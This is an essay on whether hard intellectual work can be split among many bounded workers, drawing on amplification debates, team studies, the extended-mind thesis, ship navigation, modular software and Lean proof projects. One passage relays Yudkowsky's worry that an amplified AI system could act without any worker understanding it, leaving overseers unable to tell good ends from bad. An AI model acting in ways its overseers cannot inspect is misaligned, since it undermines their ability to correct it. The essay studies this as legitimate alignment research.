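The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022, in what he presented as a deliberately one-sided rant, that ordinary companies have already tested whether people can split thinking work. He said that a business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He had seen the same thing in technology start-ups, where a product designer who could also write code did far better than a designer and an engineer working together. He argued that people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution. He also cited Ought's disappointing relay experiments, though a comment on *Solving math problems by relay* suggests there isn't much to conclude from them.

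Wentworth accepts that many problems split well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But he claims that splitting makes some insights unreachable in practice, at least for people. A plan for AI safety that relies on splitting has to split every subproblem it meets, so it could fail on a single one that people cannot divide without missing something crucial. One critic objected that very valuable companies nearly always have more than a hundred employees. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can of course do more in a month than one person can, but that the question is whether they can still do it if none of them takes on a large piece.

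Matuschak makes a similar argument in *Facilitative design practices rarely produce systems which require profound subject matter insight*. Designers often interview specialists and combine their ideas into a new system. Matuschak says that designers can only combine what they have understood, so the method cannot produce ideas that require deep knowledge of the subject. Even a designer who studies the subject hard is limited by how much they come to understand, because the creative leap has to happen in their mind. This is also a claim of impossibility, though much of the argument depends on Matuschak's claim that great creative work usually comes from one person.

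Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks that organisations built from copies of one AI system would differ from human bureaucracies in important ways. Employees' goals often differ from the organisation's, but the copies could share a goal. Developers could train one AI system in an elaborate way of working and then copy it, whereas the cost of training employees grows with their number. The AI organisation could also be enormously larger, since a hundred rounds of amplification in which each worker asks two sub-questions would approximate an organisation with 2^100 members. Outsiders also force rules on large institutions that they might not impose on an AI system's internal workings.

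Wentworth accepted the point about shared procedures but wanted people to test it. He was not persuaded by the argument from size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also doubted the argument from shared goals, because he had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Economic theory partly supports Shah about shared goals, since standard models attribute much of the inefficiency in organisations to conflicting interests.

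Neither of them fully addresses the contract example. The lawyer and the owner both want the contract to be good, so a shared goal does not help, and they may have no useful procedure to share. But a modern language model knows something about law, programming and product design, so each worker in an organisation of copies would resemble the designer who can code. A copy would still lack information that none of them had at the start, such as what this particular owner wants or what another copy discovered an hour ago. Wentworth's examples are therefore weaker evidence about general expertise in AI systems than about facts that come up during the work.

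Miton and Jackson take nearly the opposite view. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they argue that many technologies would never have evolved without ways to distribute thinking. For example, simplified controls let almost anyone drive a car, and rules against conversation help a crew avoid distraction while landing an aircraft. They accept that such methods widen the gap between using a technology and understanding it, and still think them worthwhile. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a complex technology needs one person who understands all of it, but it doesn't settle whether each important step in its development needed someone who understood a large part.

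### An invention for workers who live for one day

The most specific challenge to iterated amplification comes from Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Christiano had asked for an example of something his kind of system could not do, and Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

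Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its error. The gradient g is a list of slopes that shows how the error changes as each weight changes. It gives the steepest way down but not how soon the slope will change. That information is in the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each weight. If d is the step to take, Newton's method finds it by solving

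H d = −g.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a million million entries, which is impractical to write out. Hessian-free optimization avoids doing so. For any direction v and a small number ε,

H v ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w)) / ε,

where w stands for the current weights. One extra calculation of the gradient thus gives the product of the Hessian with v, and a standard procedure can work out a good step from a series of such products. Whoever invents this has to have derivatives, tables of numbers and step-by-step equation solving in mind together. Yudkowsky picked it because he knew no everyday comparison that would let an engineer use it without understanding calculus. A second derivative at least resembles acceleration.

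His workers are copies of one agent that is clever but knows only arithmetic. Each copy runs for one day, and by evening it can understand algebra, but the next copy starts again from arithmetic. How could a system of such workers invent Hessian-free optimization, unless they are carrying out the steps of an intelligent program they don't understand?

That last condition is important because, as Ought pointed out, a tree of workers can run any algorithm, including one that invents the method. Yudkowsky does not dispute this, and compares such a system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules. His main objection is that the system may succeed without any worker understanding how. The workers could not then tell whether it was using the method for good or bad ends, and their good intentions would not ensure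 that the system behaved well. He also doubts that less able workers would make any progress, and suggests that people of below-average intelligence who lived for one day might never invent the wheel.

Christiano agreed that these difficulties were real. He did not claim that amplification could do better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected that even people with little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers. He said the dispute was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions. He would not attempt the actual example because inventing algorithms was then far beyond machine learning, though it no longer is.

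In his reply, Christiano states what he expects but does not explain how workers who never get past algebra would arrive at calculus. However, Yudkowsky's challenge depends heavily on the limits he sets, and he concedes that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would partly avoid the problem. A language model today begins each task already knowing calculus, so a fair version of the challenge would use a concept that nobody had formed when the model was trained and that takes longer to learn than one worker has. It is much less clear whether many breakthroughs need such a concept than whether one-day workers can learn calculus.

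### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Shah himself mentions a related difficulty, quoted in Rafael Harth's *Intuition*. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could answer some hard problems immediately. Asked how, he said he had seen that the answer should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) and had then asked himself which one.

The story probably refers to a magazine puzzle that a friend read to him in Cambridge. The houses on one side of a street have numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. A man lives in a house where the numbers to his left add up to the same as those to his right, and the street has more than 50 houses but fewer than 500. Which house is his? If it is number m in a street of n houses, then

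m² = n(n + 1)/2.

Writing x for 2n + 1 and y for 2m turns this into

x² − 2y² = 1.

Ramanujan's answer covered every possible street at once. The solutions come from fractions that approximate the square root of 2, which a continued fraction generates: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408. The third gives a street of 49 houses, which is just too short, and the fourth gives house 204 in a street of 288.

A tree of workers could give each of the 449 permitted street lengths to a different person. One of them would find the house, but nobody would learn why the answer is 204 or how to find the next answer. A reader can check the algebra above in a few minutes but would probably have taken much longer to think of it.

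Harth argues that Ramanujan's flash of insight was the same kind of thinking everyone does. In his view, all thinking relies on steps that the thinker cannot inspect, which he calls primitives. Someone who catches a ball does not know how their brain predicted its path, and someone who knows that 8 times 5 is 40 does not see how the answer came to mind. Ramanujan had an unusually powerful primitive for problems of this kind. Harth thinks people speak of intuition only when they can't explain an impressive result afterwards.

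This makes the example somewhat less mysterious but, as Harth says, does not rescue factored cognition. No one can split a primitive into sub-questions. A group must either rely on the primitives its members bring or help them acquire new ones. Acquiring a strong one usually takes talent and long experience, possibly thousands of hours, which is far more than any bounded worker has. The group could start with copies of an expert but could not add much to that expert's primitives. Harth's argument is therefore strongest against splitting a problem that requires an ability existing experts also lack.

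### Small teams and distant teams

These arguments rely heavily on anecdotes and thought experiments. Studies of research teams cover far more cases, but what they measure is less directly related to whether a breakthrough needs one person who understands the whole problem.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each by how later work cited it. For a paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works in its reference list, b the number that cite both it and some of those works, and c the number that cite only those works. The disruption score is

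D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

A score near 1 means that later authors cite the paper and stop citing its predecessors, while a score near −1 means that they nearly always cite them together. As teams grew from one member to fifty, papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure, software by 50 and patents by 30. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so the reason is not simply that original thinkers prefer to work alone.

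Distance also seems to matter. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, examined about 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century and found that teams spread across cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. Distant colleagues tended to share the later, technical tasks, and less often conceived the idea or designed the research together. Lin, Frey and Wu suggest that the early work relies more on tacit knowledge, which fits Polanyi's account of discovery, but they had data only on who took part in each task and did not measure what anyone knew.

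Both results support the one-mind view only weakly. Nobody assigned the teams at random, and a project that needs a particle accelerator will have both a large team and a well-defined aim. A longer reference list can also lower a paper's score without making its idea less original, because later authors have more chances to cite one of the listed works.

Disruption scores don't measure depth either. Wu and colleagues contrast a 1987 paper on how sandpiles and similar systems organise themselves, which scored 0.86, with a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted seventy years earlier. The 1995 paper scored −0.58, among the lowest of all papers, and its senior author shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Citations show how later authors used a result, but not whether one member of the team had understood the whole problem, whether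 several had each understood half, or what a team that failed to publish had missed.

The scientists in these studies kept their memories, worked together for months and could telephone one another, so their difficulties may understate what bounded workers would lose. It is equally possible that distant teams did worse because people in different cities talk less often. That problem would be much easier to fix in AI systems that can exchange thousands of messages in an hour.

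## The view that written notes can replace one person's memory

Yudkowsky's one-day workers start again from arithmetic every morning because nothing they learned carries over from the day before. A notebook is an obvious remedy. If each worker could use it to pick up where the last one stopped, a chain of them might do the work of one person with a long memory. The best-known philosophical support for this idea is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that a notebook used by a man with a failing memory is part of his mind.

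### Otto's notebook

In an example from Clark and Chalmers, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a memory does for her. They reject the explanation that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, because it adds a needless step, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

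Clark and Chalmers rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle. Something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head. Their example is Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape for them, people would count that as part of their thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

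In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers count written notes as part of a person's memory only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can easily get at its contents, and accepts what he reads there at once. He also consciously accepted each item when he wrote it down, though they are less sure this condition is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. If Otto had instead consulted a guidebook once, they would be much less inclined to credit him with a belief about the museum's address. A worker who sees only part of a problem and reads someone else's notes is in much the same position as Otto with the guidebook.

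### The same test for a stranger's notebook

A worker who has ten minutes to advance a long project, and knows about it only from a stranger's notebook, depends on that notebook even more than Otto depends on his. The worker has it at hand throughout. But Otto has used his notebook for years and knows what sort of thing he writes in it. A worker who doesn't know that the notebook records a failed experiment has no reason to look for that entry before repeating the experiment. A standard layout would help, as would a rule that everyone reads certain pages first. One could also treat the notebook as belonging to the whole chain of workers, so that it is constantly present and only the workers change. That formally meets the first condition, but it doesn't help the tenth worker find the entry on the failed experiment.

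How easy notes are to use depends mostly on their length. A worker who has ten minutes and reads 250 words a minute would spend all of it reading 2,500 words. Reading a 40,000-word notebook would use up the time of sixteen such workers. Clark and Chalmers allow for slow access in their example of Lucy, who has a poor connection to her own biological memory but still believes what is stored there. They would hesitate to say this if she had to struggle to retrieve it and often failed. A stranger's notes can easily be that hard to use, as people in Ought's relay found when they inherited messy ones. A note such as "Tried the short one again, no better" is clear to the person who wrote it, but another worker may not know what "the short one" was.

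The chain of workers can make its notes more useful by adding summaries and an index, and by writing entries that make sense on their own. The progress files that AI agents keep are attempts to do this. A language model can also read notes far faster than a person, though it can take in only as much text at once as fits in its context window. But whoever writes a summary has to guess what later workers will need, and the short thread in Collins's sapphire study shows how easily they can guess wrong.

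The third condition, immediate trust, fails, and it probably should. Twin Otto, another of Clark and Chalmers's characters, is just like Otto except that he once wrote 51st Street by mistake, and he walks to the wrong place with complete confidence. Suppose that each of 100 workers adds one entry, that each entry has a one per cent chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the notebook contains at least one error is then

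1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Checking every entry doesn't work either, because at a minute per entry, the eleventh worker would spend the full ten minutes checking the first ten. Notes would be more useful if they recorded how each writer arrived at an entry and who has checked it since. A reader could then rely on a calculation that three people have repeated and be more cautious about a hunch.

The reader has also never accepted the entries before, so the fourth condition fails too. If the workers are copies of one AI system, a later copy might well have accepted an entry given the same evidence, but it can judge this only if the entry includes that evidence. Otto can safely forget why he believed the museum was on 53rd Street, but someone who reads "this approach looks hopeless" needs to know why it looked hopeless, in case a newer result has removed the obstacle. Meeting this condition therefore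 requires recording reasons and rejected alternatives as well as conclusions. That makes the notebook longer and so harder to use, and Naur's compiler case shows that readers may overlook even a long discussion of the design.

A notebook could satisfy all four conditions and still not replace most of what a long memory provides. Otto stores an address, which is very easy to write down. He can still read, find his way along a street and enjoy an exhibition, so a short entry is enough. Nothing in the example suggests that he could have stored his taste in paintings. Clark and Chalmers also say that a partner or collaborator could hold some of a person's beliefs if there is enough trust, reliance and access. But such a partner can answer questions and offer reminders, and usually knows the person well, which is very different from spending ten minutes with a stranger's notes.

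Even for simple facts, the comparison may overstate how much notes are like memory. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that remembering reconstructs and regulates what a person believes, so Otto's notebook does not do the same job as Inga's memory. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, she may realise without effort that the restaurant she had chosen is now too far away. Otto's entries stay as they are until he changes them. This criticism seems fair, but a chain could assign some workers to review the notes after each discovery and correct whatever no longer holds.

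### Fixing a ship's position

Human teams already do work that depends more on records and instruments than on any one person's memory. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes one such team, the navigators of a US Navy ship he calls the *Palau*. He treats the team as a single computing system whose abilities may differ from those of its members, an approach known as distributed cognition. Unlike Clark and Chalmers, who ask what belongs to Otto's mind, Hutchins asks how a group of people and their tools get the thinking done.

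When the ship enters or leaves harbour, a team of up to ten people fixes its position about every three minutes using bearings, which are directions in degrees clockwise from north. Charles Bazerman describes the procedure in *Review Symposium* (1996).

1. At a signal over the intercom, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already chosen. They look through a sight with a compass scale, read the bearing of each landmark and report it over the intercom.
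2. A recorder on the bridge writes the three numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter sets each number on a tool like a protractor with a long arm. He places it on the chart so that the arm passes through the landmark, and draws a line. If the bearing is right, the ship is somewhere on that line.
4. The three lines form a small triangle, which the plotter takes as the ship's position. Another crew member has meanwhile measured the depth of the water, and two supervisors watch over the work and interpret the results.

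The chart saves the plotter a good deal of algebra. Suppose that a landmark is a miles east and b miles north of some reference point, and that its bearing from the ship is θ. The ship's own position (x, y) must then satisfy

(x − a) cos θ = (y − b) sin θ.

A second landmark gives a second equation, and the two together determine x and y. The plotter solves them by drawing two lines and looking at where they cross.

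The third line is there to catch mistakes. Two lines will nearly always cross somewhere, even if one of them is badly wrong, but three lines come close to meeting at one point only if the bearings agree. If a landmark is 2,000 yards away and its bearing is wrong by 3 degrees, the line misses the ship's true position by

2,000 × sin 3° ≈ 105 yards,

and the triangle becomes noticeably larger.

Navigators also use a shortcut, the three-minute rule, to find a ship's speed. They measure how many yards the ship travels in three minutes and drop the last two digits, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile. Hutchins (2007) remarks in *Enaction, imagination, and insight* that virtually all ship navigators can use the rule but few know why it works.

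Somebody once understood the arithmetic, and the written rule has let navigators use it ever since without understanding it themselves. But they would get the speed wrong if the units changed. A ship that covers 1,500 metres in three minutes is doing about 16 knots, and a navigator who knew only the rule would report 15.

### How the crew catches mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams caught and corrected nearly all of them themselves. They argue that to catch an error, a person needs access to it, some knowledge of what should have happened, spare attention and a suitable perspective. A bearing taker may think of a bearing as three digits on a scale and report a direction that he would recognise as implausible if he thought about where it pointed. The plotter has to think about where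 it points because he draws the line.

The plotter can often also work out what went wrong, because he used to do the earlier jobs. Novices begin by collecting readings and move on to processing them as they gain experience, so errors tend to reach people who have done the kind of work that produced them. In one of Seifert and Hutchins's examples, someone asked a novice at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour by four o'clock. The novice marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour. A more experienced colleague who was watching saw at once that the novice had not allowed for the time needed to get there. If the ship was already one hour out, for instance, it would take three hours to reach the mark and four to return, arriving at seven. The novice should have marked a point another hour and a half to the west of the ship.

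AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* quotes Hutchins's view that the way knowledge is distributed among the team makes it "very robust in the face of individual component failure". The crew members' overlapping training only helps because they can also see and hear each other at work. This is evidence against splitting work among fully isolated workers, who can't watch someone else mark a chart or overhear a suspicious number.

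Copies of a language model would have the overlap in knowledge without years at sea, since every copy already knows what a bearing is for, but they would lack access to each other's work. A designer could have some copies read what others have done, much as some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who monitors the team without doing any of the calculations. Seifert and Hutchins point out that the team then has one less person to do the work and may find errors later than it would if people checked as they worked. A copy checking another copy's work may also overlook the same things. Giving them different tasks might help, since the plotter's job makes him see a bearing differently from the person who read it.

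More contact can sometimes do harm, though. Seifert and Hutchins warn that bearing takers who know what the number should be may be more likely to misread it as that number. Hutchins also simulated groups of neural networks that influenced each other's interpretations of the evidence. In passages quoted in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), he reports that when the networks influenced each other more strongly, they settled on an interpretation sooner and then responded only a little to new evidence. These networks were very simple, but the result supports keeping workers apart while they form their first answers, as Meyerson and colleagues did when they let independent answers compete for each move. Someone can still compare the answers afterwards, which is roughly how the bearing takers and the plotter divide their work.

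A harder test came when the *Palau*'s main gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering a narrow channel. The crew could no longer read true bearings directly and had to calculate them from the magnetic compass:

true bearing = C + D + V + RB.

Here C is the compass heading and RB is the landmark's bearing relative to the ship's heading. V, the variation, corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north, and D, the deviation, corrects for the effect of the ship's magnetism on the compass. The crew left out D and plotted 38 lines before anyone noticed.

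The plotter knew something was wrong because the triangles were getting larger. He checked the three lines one at a time and found no errors. Then he tried moving them, and saw that turning the first slightly clockwise would shrink the triangle, as would turning the second the same way. As he was about to set up the third, he stopped, went to look at the deviation table beside the magnetic compass, and came back saying "add three to everything". With three degrees added to each bearing, the triangle was small again.

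The missing information was already on a card near the compass, and every navigator knows about deviation. But the card did not help until something made the plotter think of it, which is the same difficulty Byrnes describes in meetings. Hutchins speculates that the physical feel of turning the lines clockwise helped prompt the idea. The plotter also had all three lines in front of him. Someone who had seen only one bearing could not have noticed that the same small correction would improve them all.

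This case gives some support both to those who want one mind to hold the whole problem and to those who favour notes. The plotter needed to see how the parts fitted together, and he saw it on a chart that any trained navigator could have read. His memory probably mattered too, since he complained that he kept getting enormous triangles. A worker who saw only the latest triangle might have blamed one bad reading. To do as well as the plotter, that worker would have needed a record of the earlier triangles and some reason to look at it.

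### Whether the notebook is part of a mind

Philosophers have argued about Otto ever since. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing what is connected to a mind with what is part of it. A mathematician may depend on a pencil to do a long calculation, but that doesn't mean the pencil thinks. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper have only the meaning people give them.

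Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, collects many of the responses to the original essay, including an exchange between Clark and these critics. Clark replies, there and in *Supersizing the mind*, that he never claimed a notebook thinks by itself. He argues that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that what matters is whether the notebook plays the right part in a larger system that does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was not convinced, and in *Where is my mind* (London Review of Books) he asked whether a notebook could literally be part of a mind, and whether minds have parts at all.

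Robert Rupert prefers a weaker view, that thinking is embedded in its surroundings. On this view, people depend on tools and notes far more than psychologists used to assume, but the thinking itself happens inside the person. Rupert argues that this explains the same facts without changing the idea of a mind so much. He also points out that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, people remember material better when they produced it themselves, while a notebook stores every entry equally well. Clark replies that something could work quite differently from ordinary human memory and still be memory.

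Clark has since applied his view to AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that people should judge AI's threats and promises with this in mind. Downes quotes an interview in which Clark says that outside information counts as part of someone's extended mind if it is properly integrated with what their brain knows, and that personalised AI will soon make this routine. Clark told New Scientist that he worries about what happens to people who rely on such services if the services become unavailable. That loss of access would break the first of Otto's conditions.

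A chatbot also fits the fourth condition poorly, since it often produces text its user has never seen, let alone accepted. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024), which appeared before Clark's article, proposes a separate concept for generative AI's role in activities such as writing and drawing, and lists creative atrophy and alienation among the risks. These risks mostly concern people who work with an AI system for a long time, so they apply less to a worker who stops after ten minutes.

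Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. Their example is Digital Andy, a language model connected to a store of philosophical texts. A program searches the store for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the question, so the model needs no further training on the texts. Digital Andy is in much the same position as a worker with a stranger's notebook. It can find a passage quickly if the search works, but it did not write the passage, and the passage alone does not show whether its author later changed their mind.

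For a chain of workers, it matters very little whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind or only a useful tool. In either case, if the notes leave out a failed experiment, the next worker may repeat it. But the differences critics point out between notes and memory do matter. If people remember best what they worked out for themselves, a reader may get less from a page than its writer did, and may have to redo some of the work to get the same benefit. And if marks on paper mean only what people take them to mean, the chain depends on each reader interpreting them as the writer intended.

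Someone who counts the whole chain of workers and its notebook as one mind might say that this mind understands a problem even though none of the workers does. That conclusion would do little to help the people overseeing the transit plan, who need to know whether dropping a station will ruin the passenger forecast. They can test the notes by giving them to a new worker and asking that question.

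## The view that good modules and shared formal languages make a full view unnecessary

Supporters of modules want to divide work so that nobody needs to know much about what the others are doing. Otherwise, a worker who inherits a stranger's notebook may have to read most of it to find out what matters. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions and how people solve problems, made the classic argument for modules in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He noticed that complex things often consist of parts that have smaller parts of their own.

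### Two watchmakers

In Simon's parable, Hora and Tempus both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts, but Hora prospers while Tempus loses his shop. Customers keep telephoning them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only his work on the current subassembly, because the finished ones hold together.

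Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call for each part added. The probability that Tempus finishes a watch he has started is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. The probability that Hora finishes a subassembly is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90,

and he needs 111 of them (100 small, ten larger and the watch itself). To put n parts together without a call, a watchmaker has to handle on average

(0.99^(−n) − 1) / 0.01

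parts, counting those he loses. This comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus. For Hora it is 10.6 per subassembly, or about 1,170 for the whole watch. At five seconds a part, Hora needs a little over an hour and a half, while Tempus needs 134 days without sleep. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's own rough estimate was 4,000, because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts. That is what an interrupted attempt costs, but nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts.

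A bounded worker always gets interrupted, so their work is useful only if it holds together after they leave. Simon thought partial results in problem solving could hold together in this way. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, about 500 are enough.

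The click matters because it shows that a dial is set correctly before the safe opens. Hora also knows when a subassembly is finished and where it goes in the watch. But a worker who proves a small theorem may know that it is true without knowing whether it will help with the larger problem.

### Near-decomposability

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. This rate is large if the cubicles share a partition, at most a small number ε if they share a room wall, and zero if they share neither.

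If the temperatures start out uneven, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, but the whole building takes days. Each subsystem therefore behaves nearly independently in the short run. In the long run, it depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens.

This could greatly reduce the work of checking how parts affect each other. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs. If they fall into ten groups of ten, and the groups affect each other only in aggregate, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups:

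10 × 45 + 45 = 495.

But not every problem has this structure. Simon says that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though many natural ones are, partly because systems with stable intermediate forms can evolve much faster. This evolutionary argument gives little reason to expect that an unsolved research problem will be nearly decomposable. Simon also leaves open how far the world only seems hierarchic because people fail to notice the parts that aren't.

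He also points out that an outline has no place to record how a detail of one part relates to a detail of another. An outline of the transit plan, for instance, could easily leave out the link between one station and the passenger forecast.

### What a module should hide

Simon explains why a good division helps, but not how to find one. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, gave programmers the rule that each module should hide a design decision from the others, especially one that is likely to change.

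His example is a program that reads lines of text, rotates each line so that each word comes first once, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would make each step (reading, rotating, sorting and printing) a separate module. But then every module depends on how the computer stores the lines. If the programmers pack four characters into each unit of memory to save space and later decide to stop, they have to change every module.

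Parnas instead put the storage of lines in a separate module. Other modules request, say, the third character of the second word of line 7, and do not depend on where it is stored. A change in storage then affects only that module. Separate groups can also start work sooner, because they need to agree only on a few kinds of request, not on the layout of shared tables. Parnas thought that a reader could understand this version one module at a time but the first version only as a whole, though he called that a subjective judgment.

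Brooks wanted a single set of ideas to run through a design, and he had wanted every programmer on System/360 to see the documentation for the whole system. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, he at first dismissed Parnas's advice, but in the 1995 edition he wrote that Parnas had been right.

But to follow the rule, someone has to foresee which decisions will change. Parnas himself specified the order in which his rotation module should list the rotations, which he later called a design error because it needlessly ruled out some good designs. A good programmer could have written the whole program in a week or two, so it can't have been too large for him to understand. Programmers may also overlook an assumption inside a module when they use it somewhere new, as happened with software reused in the Ariane 5 rocket.

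### How a proof assistant divides a proof

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its language. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) describes how proof assistants let many people work on one proof.

1. The organisers write the theorem in Lean, with the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean treats this as a debt that someone will pay later.
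2. They break the theorem into lemmas, which are smaller statements that together imply it, and give each lemma a "sorry" of its own.
3. Anyone can use a lemma straight away, even though nobody has proved it yet.
4. A contributor replaces a "sorry" with a proof, and Lean checks that it proves exactly the stated lemma.
5. From then on, other people can rely on the statement but cannot use anything inside the proof.

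In the last step, a machine enforces Parnas's rule. Most projects also have a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that sketches each proof, links it to the Lean code and charts which lemmas depend on which. According to Commelin and Topaz, someone working on one lemma no longer has to remember, or even understand, the context of the whole project.

Lean can't check whether the definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean. Commelin and Topaz worked on a theorem that certain objects called Ext groups are zero. If a contributor had defined every Ext group as zero, Lean would have accepted a trivial proof. The theorem depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Lean's existing library. The group therefore wrote short files of examples to show that the main objects behaved as expected. These examples are good evidence, but only someone who already knows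 how the objects should behave can judge them.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The theorem about Ext groups came from Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, and his colleague Dustin Clausen. They wanted to replace topological spaces, a basic concept in modern mathematics, with what they call condensed sets, and needed the theorem to show that condensed sets would work for analysis over the real numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Scholze found the proof in one week of July 2019, working almost entirely in his head. By Thursday he was missing one piece. He had no time to work that weekend and doubted he could rebuild the argument in his mind on Monday, so he finished it on Friday with a hangover.

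In *liquid tensor experiment* (December 2020), Scholze challenged mathematicians to check the theorem by computer. He wrote that being 99.9 per cent sure was not enough, because people would use the result without reading the proof and a mistake might never be found. He believed that nobody else had dared to look at the details. A module that people can use without understanding its contents can also hide errors in them, so strict checking matters more when the work is modular.

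The work began to divide on 20 January 2021, when Commelin (2021) announced in *liquid tensor experiment* that he and two colleagues had written the central statement in Lean, and named two strands that people could pursue independently. Scholze replied with four lemmas that someone could take on separately. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student, later saw a request for a lemma close to his own field and spent a week on it. In May 2021 the group finished the part Scholze doubted most, and on 14 July 2022 it finished the whole theorem. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) lists 18 people who worked on the formalisation.

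In *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin (2022) stresses that contributors did not need to understand the big picture. But the people who drew up the plan needed to understand much more of it. Scholze (2023) explains in *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* that the blueprint grew out of his lecture notes, which Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded. Scholze also answered questions throughout the project.

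Even so, neither planner easily grasped the whole at the start. Scholze could not keep all the objects in his head, which he compared to a computer running out of memory. Commelin had tried to understand the written proof and "failed dramatically". In March 2021 Scholze came up with an analogy. The places a driver can reach in a given time form roughly a circle, but someone who combines buses, trains and planes can reach a much more irregular set of places. He had found the proof some twenty months earlier, and he said the analogy made him understand it much better.

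The group wrote the key statements without proofs and adjusted several of them before sharing out the proofs. When they listed the properties they needed from one difficult object, they found an easier object that would work instead. This is an advantage of the modular approach, because stating exactly what a part has to do can reveal a simpler way to do it. They still had to reorganise some large proofs later, which Commelin called painful.

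### Twenty-two million questions

In 2023 Terence Tao organised a project to formalise in Lean a proof he knew well. He and three colleagues had just proved the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets that nearly keep their size when one adds their members together. He posted lists of tasks for volunteers. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that his fame helped to attract them. Tao told the Lean community (2023) that he had written only about 5 per cent of the code. One person who understands the whole can therefore leave nearly all of the detailed work to others.

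Nobody had such a proof when Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. The project was about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that takes any two members of the set and gives a member of the set. One law that a magma may obey is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and another is (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). The first doesn't imply the second, because taking the average of two numbers obeys the first but not the second. The project listed the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each law, which of the others it implies. That makes

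4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942

questions.

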